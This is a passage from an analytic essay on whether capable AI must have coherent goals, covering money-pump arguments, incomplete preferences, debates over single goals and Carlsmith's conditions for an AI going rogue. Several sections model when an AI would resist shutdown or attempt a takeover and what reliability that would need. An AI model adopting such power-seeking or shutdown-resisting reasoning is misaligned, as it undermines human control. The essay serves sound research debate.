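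An agent that knows which offers are coming can escape this simple pump by looking ahead. When it holds C, it can see that if it accepted B, it would then swap B for A and end up 3 coins down. It would rather stop at C, having lost only 1 coin. It therefore makes only the first swap, paying a coin for something it prefers to what it had.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The agent holds A, and the trader first offers to leave in exchange for a coin. If the agent refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, he will offer to swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept C at that point, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying a coin to keep A and ending up with B. The agent prefers A to B by more than a coin, so it pays, although it could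 have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, the trader can extract more than a million dollars.

The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and no worse off in any other.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

An agent without cycles still needs some way of dealing with chance before anyone can describe it as maximising expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which conditions are enough. They considered preferences between lotteries over outcomes, and they arrived at what textbooks now present as four axioms:

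- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

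The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

EU = p<sub>1</sub>*u*(o<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>*u*(o<sub>2</sub>) + …

where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability of outcome o<sub>1</sub>, and so on. Only relative values matter, since doubling every utility changes none of the agent's choices.

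Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In Yudkowsky's version of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

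*u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m)

while the second requires 0.5 × *u*($1m) < 0.45 × *u*($5m), and doubling both sides of that gives the opposite of the first.

Yudkowsky turns the puzzle into a money pump. A fair coin decides whether the player gets nothing or plays for a prize, and a switch sets that prize to either a certain million or a 90 per cent chance of five million. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of options and pays a penny to set the switch to five million. If the player wins the toss, they face the first pair and pay another penny to set it back, which leaves them two pennies worse off than if they had left the switch alone.

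A player who can stick to a plan avoids paying the second penny by deciding before the toss to leave the switch at five million whatever happens. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents can drop the axiom, as several established alternatives to expected utility theory do, without becoming irrational or exploitable. Much of the dispute over exploitation depends on whether an agent may commit to its later choices in advance.

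The theorem connects the axioms to a mathematical description of an agent's choices. It does not involve exploitation, and anyone who thinks that capable machines will satisfy the axioms has to argue for that separately. It also does not imply that the agent has a utility function stored inside it, or that it wants anything in particular.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that even if a superintelligence does maximise expected utility, this tells us almost nothing. Take any agent and write down what it would do next after every possible history of the world. Then define its utility function by

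U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less, so the agent maximises U perfectly. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Over ten steps it scores ten, and a robot that spent one of those steps bending a paperclip would score nine. No trader can exploit the twitching robot, yet nobody would say that it has a goal or expect it to seize resources.

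The same trick can make the victim of a money pump look rational. One can say that the academic who lost $60 likes changing contracts and bought three changes at a fair price. Gustafsson rules this out by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. His rule gives the axioms some content again, but it relies on a view about what it is rational to care about, and a machine's preferences might not fit that view. Shah notes that the theorem also has more content if utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, as they might for a machine that counts paperclips. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI would have such a utility function.

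In Yudkowsky's most persuasive example, a hospital administrator named Robert wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To avoid such waste, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, at least when the options are small compared with his budget, even if he would find it offensive to name the figure. The argument assumes Robert's wish to save lives and derives the consistent price from it.

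Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function only lists its actions, so it cannot be used to predict any others. "More paperclips", by contrast, is a short description that predicts behaviour in new situations. Shah himself expects that an agent explicitly programmed with a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. A defender of the original argument could therefore claim that capable machines will act as if they had simple utility functions about the outside world. That may well be true, but it depends on how people build the machines, which the axioms do not specify.

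### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Writers on AI safety had often attributed this claim to "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern bettors who accept sets of bets certain to lose, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The closest candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument while admitting that he could not reduce it to a simple demonstration. It does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

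Completeness forbids gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent offered two things has to do something, but it can still have a gap between them. A gap differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first once it contains eleven. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg, which shows a gap in their preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps are very common in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to allow for them.

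Gaps appear to make an agent exploitable. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again, since it does not prefer B to A−. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

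However, the agent's preferences did not force it to make the second trade. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent against every pump that exploits gaps, and never makes it act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can look ahead. Such an agent avoids dominated strategies, but no utility function describes it, because its preferences are incomplete.

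Gustafsson had already tried to close this escape route with a series of four offers. The agent holds the egg, and the trader offers it, in turn:

1. the egg less one dollar,
2. the egg less two dollars,
3. the album,
4. the album less one dollar.

The agent is offered, in order, the egg less one dollar, the egg less two dollars, the full album and the cheaper album. It can accept any one of these and stop, or refuse them all and keep the egg. The argument works backwards from the last offer, where the agent has a gap between the cheaper album and the egg, so it might take the album. At the third offer, refusing could leave it with the cheaper album and could not get it anything it prefers to the full album, so it takes the full album. At the second, it has a gap between the egg less two dollars and the full album, and might choose either. At the first, refusing could leave it with the egg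 less two dollars and could not get it anything it prefers to the egg less one dollar. Gustafsson concludes that a cautious agent pays the dollar, though it could have kept the egg for free.

Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An agent that has refused to pay one dollar for the egg will never agree to pay two, so it can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the policy is irrational, because only the options still open should guide a choice, and the earlier offer is gone by the time the agent faces a later one. On his view, turning down A− because A was once available is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

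Gustafsson may be right about rationality even if his conclusion does not hold for machines. He asks which preferences a rational agent may have, so he considers it irrelevant whether anyone is likely ever to meet a money pump. A prediction about AI, however, depends on what developers will build and what training will produce. A machine with a memory could follow Thornley's policy without losing money, even if philosophers judged the policy irrational.

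Shah objected that Thornley had overstated the case. In the comments under Thornley's essay, he proved a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between states of the world. If the agent cannot be money-pumped, and would pay to go from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, then it would not go from state 3 back to state 1 unless someone paid it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left an assumption unstated. They also agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. Shah thought there were plausible arguments that AI systems will have goals, but that those arguments don't rest on coherence theorems.

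### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Even where a money pump works, a machine might have little reason to protect itself. Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who had defended incomplete preferences, has since weighed the benefits of immunity to money pumps for an advanced AI against the drawbacks. An exploiter has to know the machine's preferences, possess the goods it wants and have a reason to cheat it. Without such an exploiter, the flaw does no harm. Immunity also protects against only one kind of exploitation. Fraudsters can still lie to someone with perfectly consistent preferences, and better-informed investors can still profit at that person's expense.

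Making a system's preferences coherent takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. In a complicated world, no agent can work out the exact expected utility of everything it might do. A machine that designs its own successor also faces an odd difficulty. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can remove the cycle only by giving the successor a preference it does not share. A successor that preferred A to C, for example, would spend resources replacing C with A, which the designer would consider a change for the worse. Omohundro's argument that machines will protect their goals therefore counts against his argument that they will remove inconsistencies from them.

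Bales also points to organisations that survive fierce competition without consistent preferences. Suppose a company's three directors rank three plans as Z, X, Y; X, Y, Z; and Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards often vote like this, and their companies are not obviously easy to exploit with money pumps. The comparison is only suggestive, because directors can refuse to reopen a decision, and a machine that trades thousands of times a second might meet far more people trying to exploit it.

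Continuity is an exception, because nobody has found a true money pump for it. Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. An agent that breaks the axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return for each payment.

### Reasons to close the gaps

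Yudkowsky anticipates some of these objections in his essay. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that a mathematician would not accept his demonstrations as proofs. He claims that if people cannot see a superintelligence defeating its own purposes, they should by default expect it to look at least approximately like a maximiser of expected utility. A machine much cleverer than people may well have inconsistencies that no person could find. He also argues that many lines of reasoning lead to expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable support. That is a good reason to use the theory as a first approximation. But several of those lines of reasoning assume completeness, so Thornley's objection applies to all of these, and their number is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

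There is a more direct argument that gaps in an agent's preferences do not last. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once used pizza as an example of a harmless gap. An agent will not swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, and it seems to lose nothing by refusing. Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it commits itself to a more complete set.

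An example with numbers shows how this could happen. Imagine an agent that judges every trade by two separate scores and refuses if either would fall. A coin toss will decide which of two trades it meets. One trade would raise the first score by 10 and lower the second by 1, and the other would do the reverse. The agent would refuse both, and gain nothing. If it commits itself before the toss to accepting whichever trade comes up, each score can expect to change by

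0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

The commitment is better according to both scores, and after making it the agent behaves, in these trades, as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores.

This incentive is real but limited. The agent lost out at first because it considered each trade in isolation. If it compared whole plans in advance, it would see that accepting either trade beats refusing both, and it could adopt that plan without filling the other gaps in its preferences. It would also have to keep to the plan after the toss, when one of its two scores is about to fall. Both sides of the argument therefore depend on agents being able to stick to a plan. As an agent makes more such commitments, its behaviour may become harder to distinguish from that of an agent with complete preferences.

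Whether gaps last matters for safety because developers might use them to build an agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. If the agent is merely indifferent between stopping now and stopping later, the slightest advantage to running longer gives it a reason to resist. With a gap between the two options, a small advantage would not give it that reason, just as an extra dollar does not settle the choice between the egg and the album. But if capable agents tend to close their gaps, developers could not count on this one lasting.

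### What training is likely to favour

No theorem shows that a capable machine must be consistent, but training may push it in that direction. Developers often reward systems for results, and a system that goes round in circles wastes time and resources it could have used to get better results. Training would also tend to remove a preference for going round in circles, so Shah's strange utility functions are possible but not all equally likely. Grace (2021) makes a similar reply to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. That seems right, and it leaves the empirical question of how strong the push is. Researchers have begun to study this by measuring how consistent language models' preferences are.

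The pressure towards consistency is probably uneven, because training corrects the inconsistencies that worsen a system's performance in the situations it meets and may not correct others. A trading program might become very hard to exploit in the markets where it operates but remain inconsistent about everything else. Greater intelligence could also work against consistency, since an agent that notices more differences between its options has more preferences to keep consistent. Psychologists have found that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, and the hot mess theory predicts a similar trend in machines.

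A consistent machine could still have harmless goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent might rank that history above all others. A less contrived example is ordinary route-planning software that ranks routes by average journey time. It will choose a route that takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and an hour otherwise, an average of 24 minutes, over one that always takes 25. Its choices satisfy all four axioms, but gaining power would not help it, because it only ranks the routes it is given.

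A machine with inconsistent preferences can still be dangerous. One that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might still prefer all three to being switched off, and that preference alone would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

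## Does the danger depend on the AI having a single goal?

Much of the public criticism of the paperclip maximiser concerns how many goals it has, not whether its preferences are consistent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this criticism in January 2026. Yudkowsky and MIRI replied that the number of goals had never mattered. They are right about machines whose goals can absorb unlimited resources and leave people out. For other machines, the outcome depends on what the goals are and whether they can be satisfied.

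### Amodei's criticism and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues against people who think powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In his summary, they apply instrumental convergence to training. They think a model that learns many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, also learns to seek power, either as a habit or as a means to each new task, and then seeks it in the real world.

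Amodei objected that this treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. One of the argument's hidden assumptions, he wrote, is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue that goal by whatever means work best. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing. Developers can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal.

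Amodei still has a more moderate worry. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and one that is both could eventually threaten humanity. A model trained on stories of AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. It might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might simply have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve. Amodei denies that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, but he considers it a real risk.

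Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the remark about a single goal a clear straw man and quoted a reply that Yudkowsky wrote and MIRI circulated. Yudkowsky said that he and others had talked about a superintelligence that wanted one thing because this made the mechanics easier to describe. He argued that a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce exactly the same results. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote. He added that a superintelligence is monomaniacal only in the way that people are. People never sort specks of dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, so a creature that cared only about such heaps would think people were obsessed with human things, however varied those things were.

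The record mostly supports Yudkowsky on this point. Even in Amodei's summary, the argument begins with a model trained to do many things, and no step requires it to end up wanting only one. Some months earlier, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had also published a scenario without a single goal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As they explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, part of the book's online supplement, training gives their fictional AI, Sable, tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. These tendencies develop into preferences that nobody intended. Elsewhere in the supplement, they define "wanting" as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles on the way, which a system can do with any number of aims. Still,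 the single-minded machine does appear in Bostrom's 2003 paper and in most popular versions of the story. Amodei didn't name the people he was criticising, so it is hard to say whether he misdescribed them.

Yudkowsky's reply does not address Amodei's other point, about how models pursue their goals. A machine with a hundred goals that always looks for the most effective means may be as dangerous as a machine with one. But a model that has learned to do its work in ordinary, honest ways may not look for the most effective means at all. Mowshowitz thinks this offers little protection, because an agent trying to be virtuous would also conclude that more power is good, and an agent that follows rules would conclude the same within the limits of its rules. But an agent that kept to rules against lying, theft and violence would have few ways to overpower anyone. Mowshowitz also expects the psychological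 complexity of current models to disappear as they become more capable, because he regards it as a way of coping with their limitations.

### Why a hundred goals can be as bad as one

A simple allocation problem shows why Yudkowsky thinks the number of goals is irrelevant. Suppose the world contains 400 units of resources. People let a machine use 100 of them and live on the other 300. The machine has *n* goals, such as paperclips, staples and clocks, and cares about them equally. Spending *x* units on a goal earns √*x* points, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, but there is always something to gain. The machine does best by dividing its resources equally. If it has *R* units in total, each goal gets *R*/*n*, and the total score is

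*n* × √(*R*/*n*) = √(*nR*)

With one goal, the machine scores √100 = 10 if it keeps to its allowance and √400 = 20 if it takes everything. With four goals it scores 20 or 40, and with a hundred goals 100 or 200. Taking everything doubles the score in each case. So, as in the earlier example of a machine seeking more resources, if failure would leave it with a score of 0, it will try to take everything whenever the chance of failure is below one half, however many goals it has. If it succeeds, people lose everything they live on, because none of the goals is about them.

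Several goals can lead to the same behaviour as one. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine values each paperclip at 2 points, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000. He assumes that the total value of each kind of object eventually levels off. Without that limit, if a crate of metal makes 1,000 paperclips, 500 staples or one clock, it is worth 2,000 points as paperclips, 1,500 as staples and 1,000 as a clock, so the machine makes only paperclips. Mowshowitz writes that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing" as one narrow goal, which is literally true in this case. The earlier machine, with its diminishing returns, makes some of everything, but this doesn't help people either.

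### A goal that includes people

The four-goal machine could also have a fifth goal, which adds *B* points to its score if people survive. If keeping them alive takes one unit, doing so after a takeover lowers the rest of the score from 40 to √(4 × 399), or about 39.95. The machine will therefore keep people alive if *B* is more than about 0.05, or about an eighth of one per cent of its score.

However, this does not prevent the takeover. The machine scores about 39.95 + *B* if it takes everything and leaves people one unit, but only 20 + *B* if it keeps to its allowance. People would survive on whatever terms it set. The machine would have to care about people much more to leave them in charge than to keep them alive. If it was certain to win, their staying in charge would have to be worth about 20 points to it, as much as everything it gets from its 100 units.

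Sparing humanity may take far less than one unit in 400. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over just because he could afford to. Sparing people would also take more than sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that the machine would have to watch people closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence, and that taking them apart for materials sounds much easier.

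Caring about people also has to take the right form. Suppose the machine that counts crates gained 1,900 points for every crate it spent on people and 2,000 for every crate it spent on paperclips. It would spend every crate on paperclips, although it valued people almost as highly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction between giving a machine some humanlike values and giving it the full set with a low weight. The low-weighted values would begin to count once the machine's other goals were satisfied. A machine with only something like human curiosity and a taste for conservation might seem humane but have no use for flourishing people. Even one that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day for ever.

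Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a machine with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Its preferences could also interfere with one another, so that it wanted to preserve people but edit them first, as a nature lover might want to edit out parasites that torment other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and do not expect any particular one.

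The number of goals does matter in one way, because a machine with more goals has more chances to acquire one that protects people. Suppose that each goal independently had one chance in a thousand of being the right kind of concern. A machine with a hundred goals would then have at least one such concern with probability

1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.095

or nearly one in ten. Yudkowsky's answer is that the chance for each goal is far too small for this to help. A hundred monkeys typing at random have, for practical purposes, no better chance of producing Shakespeare than one monkey. Training on human writing might make human values much more likely, he says, and still leave them very unlikely.

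Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued the opposite in a debate with Soares. He said that humans do care slightly about weaker creatures and would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on them. Nothing suggests that evolution aimed at this, so Christiano saw no reason to think that even a trillionth part of kindness would be rare in minds with messy preferences. AI systems also learn by imitating people, in settings that reward them for being kind. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half. Soares replied that humans may not have the kind of concern Christiano meant. He suspected that people who met an immature alien species would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than grant its wishes.

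The two sides differ mainly about a probability that nobody knows how to measure. The comparison with monkeys assumes that suitable concern for people is as improbable as monkeys typing a Shakespeare play, which is the point in dispute. Christiano has an actual example of a kind mind, but only one. Soares's doubts about what such kindness would amount to are harder to dismiss, because people could survive under a machine that cared about them slightly and still have a future they would hate.

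### Goals that can be satisfied

If the machine's goals have limits, the number of goals matters. Suppose spending more than 25 units of resources on a goal adds nothing. A machine with four such goals needs 100 units, which it already has, so a takeover would gain it nothing except perhaps some extra security. A machine with a hundred such goals could use 2,500 units and would want everything in the world. One unlimited goal would also give the machine a reason for a takeover, even if all its other goals had limits. Extra goals therefore make a machine more likely to care about people, but also more likely to want more than anyone could give it.

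Yudkowsky's hundred goals are of an intermediate kind. He describes them as approaching their limits at different rates without, presumably, ever reaching them. A machine like that can always gain from more resources, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose its allowance of 100 units brings it 99 per cent of the highest score it could ever have, and all 400 units would bring it 99.9 per cent. If *p* is the chance of failure, and failure means a score of 0, it will attempt a takeover only when

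(1 − *p*) × 0.999 > 0.99

which requires the chance of failure to be below about 0.9 per cent. The machine with square-root returns would have accepted anything below 50 per cent. For goals that level off, then, Yudkowsky's claim that the results are the same holds only if the machine is almost sure to win. He expects a superintelligence to be in that position, but a weaker machine would not be.

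Some safety proposals try to make use of this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommended training AI systems to be very risk averse, paying them for their work and building institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse system would rather have a modest payment for certain than gamble for control of everything. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources, provided they have not caught the system behaving dangerously and the concession doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. It argues that refusing for no good reason turns a system that might have cooperated into an opponent. These proposals could work well on systems whose wants level off at an amount people can provide, but they would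 do little to restrain a machine with even one unlimited goal and an easy way to achieve it.

### Could many goals simplify into one?

A machine might begin with many goals and end up with one. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out an argument for this as his own version of Yudkowsky's reasoning about inner misalignment, though he did not say he accepted it. According to the argument, AI systems represent what they know in more compressed forms as they become more intelligent, much as a physicist replaces a long table of observations with a short law. If a system compresses its goals too, it will move towards the simplest ones available, and these resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny shape, the "squiggles" that replaced paperclips in LessWrong's version of the story.

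The inference from compressed knowledge to simpler goals is doubtful. A system compresses its knowledge because a short rule that fits the data also tends to predict new cases. A simpler goal has no such advantage if it leaves out things the system wants. A system that likes both music and gardens would lose something by adopting a simpler goal that left out both, and by Bostrom's argument about goal stability, it should resist the change. Compression seems more likely to reshape goals early in training, while they are still forming and before the system can protect them.

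In the discussion of Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect squiggles. Under many goals, a machine scores a point for each object of some kind, and it can make the most objects by making each one as small as possible. He guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said he had never considered the question before that day and that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The rest might build something larger and more complicated, such as giant mechanical clocks, and he would not be shocked if their goals were far more complicated than human ones. He said the rest of his argument does not depend on the squiggles.

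A contributor to *seeking feedback on a critique of the paperclip maximizer*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the weaker prediction that an AI will have resolved its inconsistencies by the time it is fully a superintelligence, and will at least behave as if it had a particular goal. That goal could still combine a hundred different things. If an AI resolved its inconsistencies only after becoming very powerful, its earlier mix of motives would be a poor guide to its later behaviour, and people might no longer be able to correct it.

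### How much coherence would a takeover need?

A takeover does not require a single goal, but it does require some kind of coherence. Carlsmith gives the most careful account of how much, in a later series of essays on solving the alignment problem. He asks what must be true of an AI before it would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. Four of his conditions concern how the AI acts, and two concern what it wants:

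| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out | A thermostat |
| Behaviour driven by planning | Its plans determine what it does in the case at hand | A language model that writes a good business plan without choosing its words for their effects |
| Adequate execution coherence | It carries out the plan it has chosen instead of dropping or undermining it | A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops |
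| Consideration of rogue options | The plans it considers include seeking power | An employee who never thinks of embezzling |
| Concern with consequences | Some part of its motivation is about causing certain outcomes | A system that cares only about following a procedure correctly |
| A long enough time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it | A coding agent that must finish its task in ten minutes |

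The fifth condition requires only *some* part of the AI's motivation to be about consequences. The AI could have dozens of other motives, including rules it dislikes breaking, and Carlsmith does not assume that it has a consistent utility function. The only coherence he requires is that the AI carries out the plan in question to the end, which is close to what engineers mean by long-horizon coherence but limited to that plan. A system that constantly contradicts itself in conversation could still do this.

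The reliability an AI would need depends on the plan. Suppose a takeover takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the AI has one chance in a thousand of abandoning the plan for good. It will finish with probability 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If the chance is one in a hundred, it will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. These figures assume that the AI never resumes after a lapse, but one that kept notes often could. Lapses would matter most in plans that depend on secrecy, where one careless message could alert people, and least in plans with a few quick steps.

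An AI that meets all six conditions may still prefer to behave. Carlsmith compares its choice to that of an employee who has an even chance of getting away with hacking the company's payment system and stealing $10 million. She would have to lie and steal, and even if she succeeded she would spend her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Similarly, an AI's aversion to deceiving people could, if strong enough, outweigh an unlimited desire for paperclips. The mixture of motives Amodei describes could therefore matter, provided it includes such restraints.

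The restraints matter much less if taking over is easy. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed has little reason to worry about failure, and if there are many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that its ethical constraints allow. It would then try to take over even if it valued power only slightly more than its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk have often assumed this extreme case without defending it. He finds it disturbingly plausible if AI progress is very rapid, but far from certain. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and might help people contain the strongest one.

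The danger also depends on how consistent the AI's goals are between copies. If a single copy could take over alone, the system would be dangerous even if the other copies behaved erratically. For example, if one run in 10,000 formed a dangerous plan and kept to it, a million runs a day would include about 100 dangerous ones, although almost all the system's behaviour would look harmless. If a takeover needed thousands of copies, they would have to have compatible goals or agree on a bargain, and even identical copies might not manage this if each wanted power only for itself. Erratic goals would therefore be a better safeguard against a takeover that required cooperation than against one that a single copy could carry out.

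Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already have most of these properties at least weakly, including adequate execution coherence. He is less sure whether they consider rogue options or look far enough ahead. He expects developers to make AI better at planning and following through, even if nobody wants a power-seeking machine, because customers want systems that can finish a week-long coding project or run a company.

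## Why might smarter systems be less coherent?

Carlsmith expects AI agents to get better at following through because customers will pay for it. It is less clear that intelligence by itself would make them more coherent. According to the hot mess theory, which Sohl-Dickstein proposed in a March 2023 blog essay, it tends to make them less coherent. He summarised the theory informally as "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess".

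He was responding to the familiar argument that a superintelligence with even a slightly wrong goal would cause a disaster, and he illustrated it with the factory version of the paperclip story. He thought the argument assumed that superintelligence brings "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or human institution.

His observations made him doubt that smarter systems would be more coherent. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they change their minds, pursue conflicting aims and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehave, he wrote, they do something ill-conceived and are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. A small change in the wording of the request, or in the random numbers used to generate the answer, may produce something different. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal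 is a severe constraint, which should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

If he is right, AI failures should also be less surprising. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi behaves well until it is strong enough not to, but a model that is merely erratic will be visibly erratic at every stage of its development.

The paperclip maximiser is supercoherent by definition, so the theory counts directly against it as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's version of the danger, which requires only that an AI carry one plan through to the end, as people fairly often do.

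### Sixty entities in order

Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis with 14 volunteers, all of whom knew him personally. Each had a PhD or was working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. One volunteer listed well-known machine-learning models, another non-human organisms, a third well-known people, and a fourth institutions such as companies, governments and charities, for a total of 60 entities. Five raters, including the person who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

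The raters did not know the hypothesis, received the entities in random order, and judged either intelligence or coherence, but not both. When he averaged the rankings, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other group considered less coherent. The pattern was the same among living creatures, organisations and models.

Comparisons between the categories are harder to interpret. At the same judged intelligence, the models were rated far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution lets extra intelligence persist only in animals that use it to survive and reproduce, and that no similar pressure had shaped the models. But the comparison depends on how the five intelligence raters ranked very different things. At least one placed every organisation above every individual human, reasoning that organisations are made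 of humans, and only two placed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, above an oak tree.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The trend was still larger than the standard errors, but Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that different people may have been answering different questions. He called the study a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

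The choice of entities might also have created part of the trend. Suppose clever and dull organisations are equally common, and half of each are coherent. Someone listing organisations from memory will probably leave out the dull, muddled ones, because few people have heard of them. Every dull organisation on the list will then be coherent, but only half of the clever ones will be, even though the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally. This explanation is less plausible for the animals, since people have heard of plenty of creatures that are famous for neither quality.

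### What the raters were judging

Sohl-Dickstein worded the coherence question in three ways, which he meant to be equivalent. How well could one explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function? How well did its behaviour fit a coherent and self-consistent set of goals? How far was it from being a hot mess that undermines itself?

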